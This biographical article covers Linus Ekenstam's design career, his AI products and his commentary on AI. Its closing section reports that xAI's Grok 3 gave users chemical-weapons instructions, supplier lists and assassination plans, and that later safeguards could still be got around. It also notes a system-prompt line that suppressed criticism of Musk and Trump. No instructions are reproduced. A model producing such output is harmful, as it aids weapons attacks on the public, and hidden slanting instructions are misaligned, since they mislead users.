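# Linus Ekenstam: from product designer and founder to AI commentator

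## Who is Linus Ekenstam, and what did he do before AI?

Linus Ekenstam is a Swedish product designer and entrepreneur who lives in Barcelona and is known mainly for explaining artificial intelligence. He posts about new tools on X and writes the newsletter *Inside My Head*. Navid Moazzez's profile *Linus Ekenstam*, updated in September 2026, credits Ekenstam's reputation to his AI-generated art and his design tutorials. Ekenstam had worked in technology for roughly two decades before 2022, when he stopped working for employers and began building AI products such as BedtimeStory.ai, which generates children's stories.

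A product designer decides how a piece of software works and looks, from first idea to finished product. Much of the software Ekenstam worked on was software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and usually pay for by subscription. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video in response to a user's instruction, called a prompt. A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language.

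Ekenstam takes a broad view of the designer's job. In *Creating children's storybooks using AI* (2023), a March interview on the Not Bot Podcast, he described going from a blank canvas to a finished product and then to the first hundred or thousand customers. His profile on Product Hunt, a site where people launch new software, covers web and mobile design, email marketing, search engine optimisation, social media, and a working knowledge of the code behind an app as well as its screens. He told the podcast that this breadth can count against him, because many companies want a specialist for one narrow problem and have no place for someone who behaves like a founder. He has alternated between jobs and his own ventures.

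Almost everything known about those years comes from Ekenstam himself, through interviews and short biographies. Few of the dates are firm.

### Agencies, a studio and a failed startup

Ekenstam grew up in a town of about 40,000 people on Sweden's west coast, an hour south of Gothenburg, as he said in Startup Dad's *Male Fertility and the Fleeting Nature of Time* (2024).

Ekenstam calls himself a "hyper early adopter", and his favourite example is Facebook. In its early days, the site was hard to join without an American college email address. He had a friend at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, borrowed an old student's address there and used it to open an account. He thinks he was one of the first people in Sweden on the site.

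Ekenstam began his career designing for clients at small agencies, then opened his own studio. He sold it in 2012 and started his first SaaS business. That business, which he built on Instagram's non-public API, "failed miserably" by his account.

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program can request data or actions from another. When a company publishes its API, outside developers know which commands exist and on what terms they may use them. With a non-public API, they have to work out the commands themselves, and the owner can change them or lock outsiders out without warning. Instagram launched in October 2010 with no API for outsiders, and by December a developer, Mislav Marohnić, had reverse-engineered it, according to API Evangelist's *Instagram*. A business that depends on a non-public API is vulnerable, though Ekenstam does not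 say that this is why his failed, or what the product did. He does say that the failure was good for him because it led him to work with technology while it was still new.

Ekenstam doesn't name the studio or the Instagram business, or say which country either operated in. The buyer and the price are unknown, so his word is the only evidence of the sale. It is also unclear how many companies he has sold. Adam Fishman, who hosts Startup Dad, introduced him as someone who had founded and sold several, and Ekenstam said in that interview that he had sold "a few". The studio is the only company he identifies as sold, and the business that followed it failed, by his own account. The description of his show, *Linus Ekenstam Podcast*, calls him a "serial entrepreneur", which would be fair based on the number of companies he has started, regardless of how many he sold.

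### Typeform and the virtual-reality demonstrations

His best-documented employer is Typeform, a Barcelona company that makes interactive online forms and surveys. When Hillery interviewed one of its two founders in October 2016 for *Typeform's David Okuniev* (Hillery, 2016), the company had 135 staff, including 12 designers. Seven designed the product, and five made graphics and video as a kind of in-house advertising agency.

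Okuniev described how product designers worked at Typeform, though he did not mention Ekenstam. They worked in small groups inside larger teams of engineers and product owners (the people who decide what a team builds next). For each feature, they mapped the user's path through the screens and made a prototype, then handed both over with the final artwork. Engineers came to weekly design reviews so that little in the handover would surprise them.

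Ekenstam says that one of the founders hired him directly and that he was one of the first employees, or at least one of the first in design. He gives no starting date, so the 2016 headcount doesn't show how early he joined.

Ekenstam says he ran a virtual reality experiment at Typeform in 2016 or 2017, around the release of the Vive headset. He got the chief technology officer to approve everything he needed, including a custom-built PC, and set it up in the basement. Colleagues booked sessions, and Ekenstam says he ran every demonstration himself, for all 250 employees. Typeform had only 135 people in October 2016, so either the demonstrations ran well into 2017 or later, or the number he remembers is too high.

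Nothing came of it professionally, and in 2023 he told Not A Bot Podcast that he still had not built anything in VR. He believes he changed his colleagues' minds about the technology, though his own account is the only evidence. He also admitted he had been bullish on VR "way too early", but he remained bullish on it. He thinks AI caught on faster because a headset is bulky and shuts the wearer off from other people, whereas AI tools work on the screens people already have. Someone can put a result online and others can try the same thing within minutes.

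### Advice on designing conversations

Ekenstam's one substantial piece of writing from this period concerns chatbots. Ekenstam, in *7 Principles of Conversational Design*, an undated article for UX Magazine, refers to "our content team at Typeform", so he most likely wrote it while he worked there. Conversational design means planning the exchange between a customer and a service, whether a person or a program does the answering. His principles are:

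- Engage: respond readily, but don't interrupt.
- Recall: keep track of the context, and don't ask for things you already know.
- Anticipate: predict what the user needs where you can.
- Adapt: let the conversation find its own rhythm, without mechanical rules.
- Reflect: repeat important details back to confirm them.
- Pull: use cues, directions or instructions to steer.
- Flow: if people do the answering and nobody is online, leave a simple message; if a bot does, don't bombard the user after the first message.

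The method behind the list is to write sample dialogues early, much as a designer sketches rough screens before drawing finished ones. Ekenstam uses the example of an online clothes shop. On her first visit, a customer named Maria gives her name and asks for casual summer dresses. Later she buys one in light blue, size small, and gives her address. When she returns a month after that for the same dress in black, the shop only has to check that her size and address haven't changed.

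By then the shop has a record of her name, the item, its size and colour, the season and where she lives. Under Ekenstam's rule, the service should ask about a stored fact only when there is reason to doubt it, and should then ask her to confirm it ("Are you still at...?"), never to supply it from scratch. He compares this to forgetting someone's name at a party and asking how they spell it.

The comparison is slightly awkward because the party trick works by hiding the lapse. Ekenstam calls it "using psychology to do your bidding". Elsewhere he says one merit of an imperfect exchange is that the customer can't tell whether they are talking to a bot. He does want the service to be honest about what it is trying to do, but he doesn't ask for it to disclose that it is a machine.

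For him, steering is mostly a matter of wording. A reply such as "thanks, I'll look at that and get back to you" tells the customer what happens next and lets the business decide when to reply. He considers tone just as important, listing greetings from "Greetings" to "Yo" and treating the choice among them as part of a company's brand. He thinks a service should match the customer's register, including slang, and keep the conversation moving forward, because a bot that loops back to earlier questions reveals that it is a bot.

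This is a practitioner's advice, and Ekenstam reports no user tests and compares no alternatives. He says that most of what applies to chatbots comes from older work on the psychology of conversation, from customer support and from watching good teachers. He also wrote that natural flow was among the hardest things to achieve without very sophisticated software to recognise what a user wanted and compose a reply, and that computers could not yet pass the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. His scripts and tricks were ways to work around these limits, which large language models have since greatly reduced.

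### From Hotjar to Sensive

Hotjar makes software that shows website owners how visitors click and scroll through their pages. Ekenstam's time there is the least documented part of his career. His UX Magazine author biography, *Linus Ekenstam*, lists Hotjar between Typeform and Bamboo among his past design roles but gives no dates or duties, and he leaves it out of his Product Hunt profile.

Ekenstam was head of design at Bamboo. Product Hunt's *Linus Ekenstam* describes it as an app that collected spare change from everyday purchases, such as coffee or lunch, and invested it in a mix of gold, silver and digital assets that the user chose. The site credits him as one of the app's makers in September 2019.

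He then spent "a year or so" working with a good friend, Jenny Gyllander, at Thingtesting, the site she had founded for shoppers to discover and review brands. It grew out of an Instagram account where she reviewed products in her spare time. Many of the brands sell directly to consumers online rather than in shops. Ekenstam later saw the same pattern in AI, where new tools were appearing faster than anyone could sort them.

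Ekenstam's last employer seems to have been Flodesk, which sells email marketing software by subscription. He was its principal product designer, a title that usually means a senior specialist who shapes the product but doesn't necessarily manage a department. In March 2023 he described Flodesk as a recent job and a rather successful company, then said he had stopped working for others the year before.

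Alongside these jobs he co-founded Sensive, a mental health startup whose app combines a mood tracker with a journal, though he has not said when. On Product Hunt he describes Sensive as what he is building "right now" and lists Flodesk among his past jobs, which suggests that Sensive came after he left employment. But his UX Magazine biography lists him as co-founder of Sensive and an executive at Thingtesting at the same time. If Thingtesting came before Flodesk, as the order of his own list implies, Sensive started as a side project while he was still employed. He continued working on it after those jobs ended, and by 2024 he was adding an AI coach.

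### Which job titles hold up

The biographies differ on how senior Ekenstam was. An older profile on Moazzez's site, Navid.me's *Linus Ekenstam*, does not match the newer one.

| Company | Product Hunt (his own profile) | UX Magazine | Navid.me (older) | Moazzez (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typeform | Senior Product Designer | design role | Lead Product Designer | head of design |
| Hotjar | not listed | design role | not listed | not listed |
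| Bamboo | head of design | design role | not listed | not listed |
| Thingtesting | Head of Design & Product | Chief Product Officer | not listed | not listed |
| Flodesk | Principal Product Designer | not listed | Principal Designer | principal designer |

Some of the differences in his job title are probably due to promotion. A senior designer at a growing company can easily become a lead designer, and each biography may date from a different time or use the title that sounded best.

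The claim that Ekenstam was "head of design" at Typeform is harder to believe. Okuniev told Hillery in October 2016 that he still led design himself, alongside running the company. Ekenstam could have taken over later, but then it is odd that he claims only the senior title on his own profile. Moazzez writes of "head of design at companies including Typeform", but most likely Ekenstam held that title at Bamboo and it was mistakenly applied to Typeform as well.

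Under both of his Thingtesting titles, Ekenstam was in charge of the product and its design. The titles differ mainly in rank, since a chief product officer is normally one of a company's top executives. Neither biography is dated, so it is unclear whether one title replaced the other.

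## Why did he leave employment in 2022, and what did he build with AI?

Ekenstam left employment in 2022 without a plan. He told the Not A Bot Podcast in March 2023 that he was done selling his time to an employer, because he could never get that time back. After years at successful companies, he had enough money to take a risk without worrying about rent or food. He hadn't had a plan the first time he started a business either, and his approach now was to "build stuff, throw it at the wall and see what happens". He knew only that he wanted to work with the newest technology he could find.

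### How AI drew him in

A year or a little more before the interview, friends of Ekenstam's began building products on AI companies' APIs. He thought the results were clever but useful to only a few people. He changed his mind when he saw what developers were making with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, because people could use it by writing to it in ordinary language. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which generate images from written descriptions, came next. Ekenstam had watched social media grow out of several technologies that arrived close together and built on each other. He thought AI was starting to do the same, and he wanted to get involved early.

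His dates are imprecise. He remembers taking AI seriously around the time OpenAI announced GPT-3. That was in 2020, but the rest of his story fits better with November 2021, when OpenAI opened the model to developers without a waiting list.

He also told the podcast that, for the first time in his career, he was "really worried about actually being out of a job". He responded by getting as close as he could to the technology that might replace him. He could use his two decades of product experience to build things with AI models, though he could not work on the models themselves because he is not a researcher or machine learning expert. Later in the interview, when the host said that technology wouldn't stop for anyone, Ekenstam replied "sadly" and repeated that he expected to be automated out of his work.

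This fear is a better explanation for his choice of AI than for his resignation, which he attributed to time and money. He described the fear in the present tense four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of it may have developed after he left his job.

### BedtimeStory.ai and the problem behind it

BedtimeStory.ai, Ekenstam's best-known AI product, started as a side project. He and his two co-makers, Jennie Dalgren and Brian Foody, wanted to learn by combining several AI models into something they would use themselves. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Dalgren also led the education team at Technigo, a learning community founded by women, and that Ekenstam and Foody had studied together in Ireland. Ekenstam called Foody a colleague on the podcast and didn't mention Ireland.

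All three are parents who read to their children, and Ekenstam described two problems with bedtime stories. Printed books become repetitive and can't be personalised. Parents also make up stories, sometimes to help a child deal with something that happened that day, but when the other parent has to tell the same story the next night, they don't know how it went and the child complains that it is wrong. Ekenstam wanted AI to help him tell stories, and said he never meant it to take him out of the process.

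Any written story would solve the second problem, since both parents could read the same text, but with AI neither of them has to write it.

Foody was more interested in teaching. In *BedtimeStory.ai*, the makers' launch post on Product Hunt, he described seeing ants with his child and then creating a story about what ants do all day. A plant could lead to a story about photosynthesis, and vegetables at dinner to one about magical broccoli on an adventure.

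### From a short prompt to an illustrated story

The generator worked in four steps:

1. The parent typed a prompt, which could be anything from one word to a small story. They could add the child and other family members as characters, and choose a genre, a style and a moral.
2. Software that the makers called a "prompt engine" prepared the request, and GPT-3 wrote the story.
3. A second model made the pictures. The Decoder identified it as Stable Diffusion.
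4. The site gave the story its own web address, where the family could find it again. It also kept users' stories in a library open to everyone.

The launch post doesn't explain the prompt engine. Products of this kind normally insert the user's few words into a much longer instruction that also sets the story's length, reading level and plot structure, so the parent doesn't need to know how to write a good prompt. That would fit with Ekenstam's view, in Building the Metaverse's *AI Storytelling and Narrative with Linus Ekenstam* (May 2023), that schools had no need to teach children prompt writing because he expected the skill to become unnecessary. He and the host, Jon Radoff, also discussed BedtimeStory.ai and the issues that AI products for children raise.

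Ekenstam thought children's stories were a very good use of a large language model. They are short, follow a strict narrative and usually repeat the same pattern, so a model can reliably write good ones. The models of 2022 tended to lose track of characters and plot over long texts, but a bedtime story ends before that becomes a serious problem.

The Decoder's tests mostly support him. When the reviewer asked for a Harry Potter sequel about Harry's children, the generator named all three correctly and set the story in the Forbidden Forest without being told to. With the reading age raised to 12 and over, it produced a more complicated plot in which Lucius Malfoy took over as Potions professor. A request for a Dickensian orphan in nineteenth-century London produced a boy called Oliver who sheltered from the rain in a bookshop and befriended its owner. The stories were all well written but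 very basic, and at only 400 or 500 words they had little room to develop a character.

The pictures were less reliable. They looked like watercolours and captured the architecture of Hogwarts and the London slums well, but the faces and hands were poor. Image generators commonly had this fault at the time, and it was a problem for a product meant to put a particular child into the story.

The makers also promised stories in any language, though they said widely used languages gave the best results. The Decoder found about 20 languages available, not including Vietnamese.

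### Launch and first users

Product Hunt's *BedtimeStory.ai* (2022) gives the launch date as 22 December 2022, but the site had already been online for ten days. It therefore opened to the public around 12 December, less than two weeks after ChatGPT. A Product Hunt commenter who had followed the project from the start said the makers had built it in weeks.

New users got five free stories with one picture each. A subscription cost $9.99 a month or $99 a year and included unlimited stories with six pictures each. Product Hunt members who signed up by Christmas Day got 20% off for life. The makers seem to have tightened the limits later, as The Decoder, writing in March 2023 or afterwards, described a paid plan limited to 30 stories a month and five pictures per story. Subscribers could also delete their stories from the public library, and they owned the rights to what they made.

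In a promotional post, the makers reported more than 12,000 visitors, 2,500 new members and 6,400 stories in the first ten days. Roughly one visitor in five signed up, and the average member made two or three stories, about half the free allowance. These figures don't show how many people paid or came back. The Decoder later found about 6,000 stories in the public library, fewer than the makers had reported. Use may have dropped quickly after launch, but the library may also have left out some stories, including those that subscribers deleted.

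Much of the early attention came from one reply on Twitter, now X. Someone had made a children's book with the image generator Midjourney, and Ekenstam replied with a link to BedtimeStory.ai, not expecting anyone to click on it. The reply went viral, and he says it brought a few thousand sign-ups in one day. He doesn't say which day, but if it was one of the first ten, those sign-ups account for most of the 2,500 members.

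### The objections and his answer

The reply also brought him a lot of criticism. Some people found the idea disturbing and asked what kind of father he was and what future he wanted for his children. Others said the artwork was stolen. Ekenstam remembers the enthusiasts as a group between these two camps. Parents were warmer on Product Hunt, where one wrote that the stories captivated their daughters and were a relief after reading the same books over and over. However, comments on a launch page tend to be friendly, since many come from people who know the makers or want to encourage them.

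Ekenstam called the argument a "healthy debate" and said he understood the objections, but he wanted to build things and "slowly" backed out. Enough people liked the product for him to continue.

Ekenstam has an answer to the objection about parenting, because the parent still chooses the subject and reads the story aloud. When Ryan Hoover, the founder of Product Hunt, joked under the launch post that an AI voice would bring "automated parenting" closer, Ekenstam replied that he wasn't sure the parenting role needed automating. He did want audio, but he planned to start with parents recording themselves. An AI voice would fill in where there was no recording, and families could play stories through a smart speaker. Three months later, he was still listing the pros and cons of text-to-speech tools against the features the team needed.

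He gave the podcast no comparable answer about the art. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on huge numbers of images from the web without asking the artists, and building a popular product on the model doesn't settle whether that was fair. The text raises a similar problem because, as The Decoder pointed out, the Harry Potter characters are J. K. Rowling's intellectual property, and the generator readily wrote new adventures for them.

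### A "narrative company"

Ekenstam wanted BedtimeStory.ai to grow beyond bedtime stories. The makers had picked the name partly because "bedtime story" was a popular search on Google and because a narrow product was easier to build and market. The next step was a library of public stories that parents could search and filter, much as Medium hosts articles. He also imagined stories for schools, and stories that a young person going through a hard time could use with a therapist.

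In the long run he hoped to run a "narrative company", where people would produce stories of any kind, for children or adults. Anyone could put a simple website in front of GPT-3, and he already saw plenty of competitors doing it. He wanted to build the larger company partly because having its own technology and intellectual property would make it harder to copy. He admitted that this would be very hard to do.

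When he spoke to Startup Dad in May 2024, he still described BedtimeStory.ai as a way to create stories for kids. By then, it could save characters for families to reuse in later stories, and he called it the AI project he had worked on longest. He didn't mention the narrative company.

### Konch.ai and Flocurve

Not A Bot Podcast introduced Ekenstam as chief marketing officer of Konch.ai and co-founder of BedtimeStory.ai. Konch makes software that transcribes audio, adds subtitles to videos and turns transcripts into blog posts, according to Capterra's *Konch Cost & Reviews*. Ekenstam didn't discuss the job in the interview, so it is unclear when he started, how much time it took or whether Konch paid him. The title is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had stopped working for others, unless he owned part of the company or worked there on his own terms.

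His biography on X has also listed him as co-founder of Flocurve, probably the sales tool of the same name, which uses AI to find potential customers on LinkedIn and write to them.

### An AI coach for Sensive

Ekenstam also tried to add AI to Sensive, his mood-tracking app. In *Using AI for Emotional Expression Analysis*, a thread from around the start of 2023, he looked at models from Hume.ai that estimate emotion from a person's voice, face or writing. One model distinguishes 37 kinds of facial movement, and another scores sounds such as laughs and sighs against 67 descriptions. He was excited about using them to improve Sensive, but the thread describes no finished feature.

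He later settled on a coach that users could talk to about their journals. He introduced it in a thread, most likely from 2023, preserved on Typefully as *Update on Sensive*. The app could already show mood scores alongside Apple Health data, and the coach would draw on these and the journals.

Ekenstam tested it on himself with more than 400 of his journal entries. After a few conversations, it had produced a personal development plan with short-, medium- and long-term goals and suggested when he should turn to a human professional. He called the findings promising and opened a waiting list for an early test version.

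This is very weak evidence for a mental health product. He reports only on his own use, and a plan that sounds sensible may not improve anyone's mood. He wrote that the coach should be secure and private, and that it could be powerful "if done right", but he didn't explain in the thread how he would protect the journals or what the coach would do if a user were in danger. In May 2024 he told Startup Dad that he was still working on the coach.

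In the same interview, he said he was dipping his toes "potentially into hardware" because he saw many gaps in the market for devices built around AI. He didn't say what he might make.

### What was still running in 2026

Konch shows the clearest signs of activity. Capterra listed it in 2026 with prices from $10, and in May 2026 the latest review on G2's *Konch Reviews & Product Details* was about two months old. Neither page names Ekenstam, so he may no longer be involved. G2 also lists Flocurve.

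Sensive was still available for free in Apple's App Store in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *Análisis de la app Sensive Mood Tracking para 19 de mayo*. The app's description in *Sensive Mood Tracking*, a page in the AppfelStrudel app directory, doesn't mention an AI coach. Perhaps the coach never got past testing, or perhaps nobody updated the description. The directory shows only 28 ratings, though Apple counts ratings separately for each country.

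It is less clear whether parents could still use BedtimeStory.ai to make stories in May 2026. Its Product Hunt page was still online then and still listed all three makers, but Product Hunt keeps pages for products that have closed.

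## What does he publish about AI, and what does he argue?

Ekenstam publishes mostly on X, where he posts news about AI tools and tutorials on how to use them. Before he had an audience, he experimented with DALL-E 2 and posted pictures made by "outpainting", in which the model extends an image beyond its original edges. One of OpenAI's founders wrote to him privately to call it a really cool use case. By March 2023 he had "amassed a bunch of followers", as he told Not A Bot Podcast, by sharing what he learned as he learned it.

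An undated profile on Navid.me, online by August 2025, lists his audience as more than 143,000 followers on X and 16,000 weekly readers of his newsletter, *Inside My Head*. Moazzez's newer profile, updated on 30 September 2026, lists more than 24,000 newsletter subscribers. The two newsletter figures may not measure the same thing, since many subscribers never open an issue.

Many of the people he reaches are new to AI. The podcast host Cal Fussman had always felt behind in technology, and Lanos writes in *Linus Eckenstam* that a conversation with Ekenstam "opened the door" to AI for Fussman.

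The newsletter offers tutorials, opinion pieces and answers to readers' questions, some free and some for paying subscribers. In May 2024 Ekenstam told Startup Dad that it was "supposed to be weekly" but that he wrote more in some weeks and less in others. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists *Inside My Head* as twice weekly. But in June 2026 it showed only 59 issues, about seven months' worth at that rate, though Ekenstam had been writing the newsletter since at least March 2023. The newest issue was then about a year old. In September 2026 the newsletter had 24,000 subscribers but, unless he resumed over the summer, had not published a new issue in more than a year.

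The newest issue of his newsletter is titled "Theater of Power and the Cost of Stupidity". The previous issue was a notice that someone had hacked his X account, and the one before that, "The Age of (humanoid) Robots", came out about two years before June 2026. The newsletter meant Ekenstam could still reach his readers by email when he couldn't trust his main account.

He has also tried longer formats. In May 2024 he was starting a YouTube channel, and joked that it had between two and five followers. He started the *Linus Ekenstam Podcast* in 2025, and his first guest was Javi Lopez, a co-founder of the image tool Magnific. For the second episode, released on 5 June 2025, he interviewed Julie Zhuo, a former vice president of product design at Facebook who later co-founded the data company Sundial. They talked mostly about management, feedback and taste. On AI, Zhuo advised young designers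 to use it as an amplifier, not a crutch, and argued that people still have to decide which problems are worth solving.

### Choosing tools while companies pitch

Ekenstam finds it harder to choose what to show his followers than to choose tools for his own products. He told the Not A Bot Podcast that he considers whether a tool is useful to other people or only to him, and whether it could have 20 million users within a year. He also considers whether the idea will still make sense in a year, because that affects how much time he should spend on it.

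Meanwhile, many companies were writing to him to pitch their products. He didn't say in the interview whether he accepted money or free access in return for posts, or how he would disclose it. When the host asked which three tools a beginner should try, he named ChatGPT, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. He left out Konch, where he had the title of chief marketing officer.

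His clearest commercial connection is with Freepik, a company in Málaga that sells AI tools for making images and video. Ekenstam hosted the 2025 Málaga edition of Upscale Conf, a conference about AI and creative work. Freepik sponsored it and used it to launch a product, according to Irish Tech News' *Upscale Conference 2025 reviewed, Amplified Imagination from Málaga* (2025). The conference paid for the reviewer's travel and accommodation, which may partly explain the review's favorable tone.

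Ekenstam has other links to Freepik. He recorded the Zhuo interview at the San Francisco edition of the conference, and the Luma event page *Adapt & Thrive* lists him as a creator on a panel with Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca. Freepik also owns Lopez's company, Magnific, and is credited for the picture on the newest newsletter issue. None of the coverage mentions a fee, though companies usually pay the host of such an event. Readers may reasonably keep these links in mind when he recommends a Freepik product.

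### Two forecasts from 2023

To judge whether a tool will last a year, Ekenstam has to guess where the technology is going. He made two such guesses on the Not A Bot Podcast in March 2023, and there is now some evidence about both.

The first was that prompting "definitely will go away". Image generators at the time responded best to strings of keywords, such as "portrait, 35mm, soft light, highly detailed", and people traded lists of the words that worked. Ekenstam thought learning these keywords was a waste of time for anyone who didn't plan to sell prompts soon. He said half of Midjourney's documentation from three months earlier was already out of date. He expected people to describe what they wanted in ordinary sentences and to supply pictures as well as words. His example was ControlNet, a new method that let users set the composition of an image with a sketch or a pose.

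He was right about the keywords. In February 2025, VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that users of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, were turning plain-language instructions into working games and applications. Creative Bloq's *Upscale day 1 takeaway* described the first day of Upscale in Málaga as being about intent and taste, not really about tools or prompts. The Creative Bloq article is weaker evidence, because Freepik sells tools meant to spare people the technical work.

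Prompts themselves are still in use, and some have become products. The writer Robin Sloan describes a library of interface components with a "copy prompt" button. A developer picks from a few options, copies the resulting text and pastes it into a conversation with an AI agent. Sloan thinks this text has replaced the installer file as a way to distribute software.

Exact wording still matters to AI companies too, because they write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok 3's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Someone at xAI had added the line, which could have affected what millions of people read.

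The narrow forecast came true, but Ekenstam's broader suggestion that prompting might be a thing of the past "two models down the road" did not. His practical advice has lasted better than either. He told people to learn principles for communicating with AI that give consistent results, rather than memorise the quirks of one version of one tool.

Ekenstam's second forecast was that the number of AI tools and models in use would shrink. In March 2023 he estimated that about 2,000 AI tools were worth a look, with 20 or 30 in each category and around ten websites listing them. He expected only a few of 25 AI text editors to be left after a year, and wondered whether anyone would need even those once operating systems had the same features built in. He also expected general models to replace the thousands of specialised ones that developers were sharing online, until perhaps five could do all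 the work. He was less sure about this, and admitted that he was rambling.

In late 2025, making a short video still took more than one model. Cian Walsh, who reviewed Upscale for Irish Tech News, got ideas for scenes from ChatGPT, made the images in Midjourney and animated them in Kling, then added stock footage and edited the result. Freepik designed Spaces, which it launched at the conference, for people who work this way. Teams can connect several steps on a shared canvas and compare the results there. For these users, consolidation has happened more in the software around the models than in the models themselves.

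Separate creative tools can still make a lot of money. Freepik, since renamed Magnific, had US$230 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), according to WiFi HiFi. That is evidence against the idea that a few general models would leave no room for anyone else, but one company's success doesn't show how many of the 2,000 tools survived, and many of the simple ones have probably closed.

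Ekenstam also told Startup Dad in 2024 that the term "AI" would fade as the technology became simply the next version of software. Cuenca made a similar prediction in Irish Tech News' *Magnific CEO Joaquín Cuenca on deepfakes, copyright, creativity*, where he compared AI to computers and the internet and said that at some point "we'll not even talk about it".

### Janitor, gardener, optimist

Ekenstam dislikes labels but has given himself several. In 2023 he called himself a "digital janitor", explaining only that he had done many different things online over 20 years.

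By 2024 he was an "AI gardener". He told Startup Dad that gardeners tend their plants and hope for the best, because so much of what affects a garden is outside their control. He thinks working with AI is similar, because you can do a lot and still not get what you wanted.

The comparison suits large language models. Their developers choose the training data and the method, and can adjust the model afterwards, but they don't write its behaviour line by line as they would in ordinary software. They learn much of what it can do by testing it. Ekenstam also likes that the label is modest. He won't call himself an expert and prefers to be the least knowledgeable person in the room, so that he can ask stupid questions.

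His newsletter biography less modestly describes him as an "AI Evangelist & AGI Optimist" who teaches subscribers to use the latest tools to "future proof" themselves. In the technology business, an evangelist promotes a product or an idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. The biography doesn't give his definition of AGI or a date by which he expects it, so "optimist" describes only his attitude.

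Ekenstam's promotion of AI is hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody fully controls it, since that belief is a reason to be careful about promoting it. In 2024 he agreed that plenty of bad things could happen, but said he chose to be optimistic and to believe in humanity. He described his mission as helping to bring about a better future.

### What he hopes for

Ekenstam's most developed hope for AI is that it will tailor learning to each person. He told the Not A Bot Podcast that large language models would let teachers and parents adapt material to each child, including the questions that check what the child has learned. He knew of people building such a tool for children with ADHD or learning disabilities. In 2025, he and Zhuo discussed how AI could speed up learning by adapting to the way each person learns.

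He thinks children will need different skills as a result. In his own generation, the people who did well were almost librarians, good at finding and sifting information. He expects the next generation to do well by asking good questions. In 2023 he predicted that Google would come to look like an old landline telephone.

A year later he added that people will also need some base knowledge, so that they can compare the answers and pick the best. A child who knows little about a subject may not know what to ask, and can't easily tell a good answer from a wrong one that reads just as well. Ekenstam's prediction therefore gives schools a reason to keep teaching facts, even if children can ask a machine for them. He offers no studies of children learning this way, and his confidence seems to come from using the tools himself.

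He also expects people to have relationships with machines, and to find this "super normal" within ten years. While building Sensive's AI coach, he found he could imagine having a good relationship with it, an idea he would have rejected four years earlier. In the Zhuo interview, he described how an AI assistant's feedback had jarred him emotionally, and used the story to argue that hearing an unexpected truth is valuable. He doesn't address the risk that a company might design a companion to flatter people to keep them subscribed.

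Part of his confidence comes from science fiction. He believes that what writers imagine tends to become real 10 to 40 years later, and compares the communicators and tricorders of *Star Trek* with smartphones and the AI Pin, a small wearable assistant. The AI Pin's maker, Humane, shut it down in February 2025, less than a year after launch. It is also easy to remember the fictional inventions that became real and forget the many that never did.

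Ekenstam and other speakers at Upscale argued in 2025 that combining existing media is as natural as making something from scratch. Irish Tech News compared this to the birth of hip-hop, whose producers built new tracks from old records. This partly answers the people who told him in 2022 and 2023 that AI artwork was stolen, since artists have always borrowed. But listeners can often recognise a sample, and record companies came to require permission and payment for sampling. Someone who generates an image usually can't tell whose work the model learned from, so there is nobody obvious to ask or pay.

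### Roadblocks and the Grok warning

Apart from losing his own job, Ekenstam seems to worry most that society will fall into "the same traps as we did with social". He thinks social media will affect people for far longer than anyone anticipated. He doesn't name the traps, but asks for vigilance. He also doubts that anyone can stop AI. In 2023 he said that governments can try their best to regulate it, but that it can't be taken back and computing power is still growing exponentially. He thinks each generation now faces so much more change than the last that people can no longer rely on their elders for advice about how to live.

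He concluded from this that people should stay vigilant, but not get too cautious or put up roadblocks just for the sake of it.

But people who want to delay a product normally have some harm in mind, so the advice doesn't help anyone decide which delays are justified. Together, his own two worries also support more roadblocks, at least for the most dangerous uses. The damage from social media became clear only after billions of people were using it, when it was much harder to fix. If AI can't be withdrawn after release, the best time for a safeguard is before release, when there may be little proof that it is needed.

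His position has some merit. Delay also harms people, such as a child who could have learned to read with a personalised tool, and vague fears can hold up almost anything. A badly drawn hand in a bedtime story does little harm, and the makers can fix it the next day. The case for waiting is much stronger when a mistake could kill people.

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, Ekenstam wrote on X that the model had given him hundreds of pages of detailed instructions for making chemical weapons and a list of suppliers. He also posted that it had produced plans to assassinate Musk and other well-known people. In a video quoted in The Daily Dot's *Turn it off*, he said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI's team to get them to remove some of this material or "just turn it off", at least for a while. "If you release a model into the world, you also have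 enormous responsibility," he said.

xAI then added safeguards, though VentureBeat reported this on Ekenstam's word and quoted no comment from the company about the weapons. Ekenstam wrote that the safeguards seemed to be working at first, but that it was still possible to get around some of them.

The Daily Dot also covered posts from several other users who described similar experiences, so the problem was not confined to one conversation. Neither outlet reported a test of whether the instructions would have worked. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, doesn't establish this either, because it relies on press coverage and uses AI-generated summaries.

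The episode clarifies Ekenstam's position. He was asking for a drastic roadblock, but for a specific danger and from the company that had created it, which is consistent with his 2023 advice. It also shows a gap in that advice, since he was checking the model after its public release. xAI had a team that could change Grok's behaviour quickly. The line about Musk and Trump was in Grok's system prompt that same week, and Nolan (2025) reported the company's explanation of how it got there in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

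xAI has since acknowledged the general risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, accepts that without safeguards, advanced models could make it easier for bad actors to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that a later investigation by the British radio station LBC found that Grok, despite its safeguards, would still give users dangerous information about chemical and biological weapons. The British government responded that xAI "cannot go unchecked". On the defence think tank RUSI's page about the investigation, an expert said that such information widens the pool of people who might use chemical agents, and called for strong laws requiring technology companies to prevent misuse in advance. Ekenstam had asked xAI to act once the danger was public,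 whereas such a law would require a company to look for it before release.
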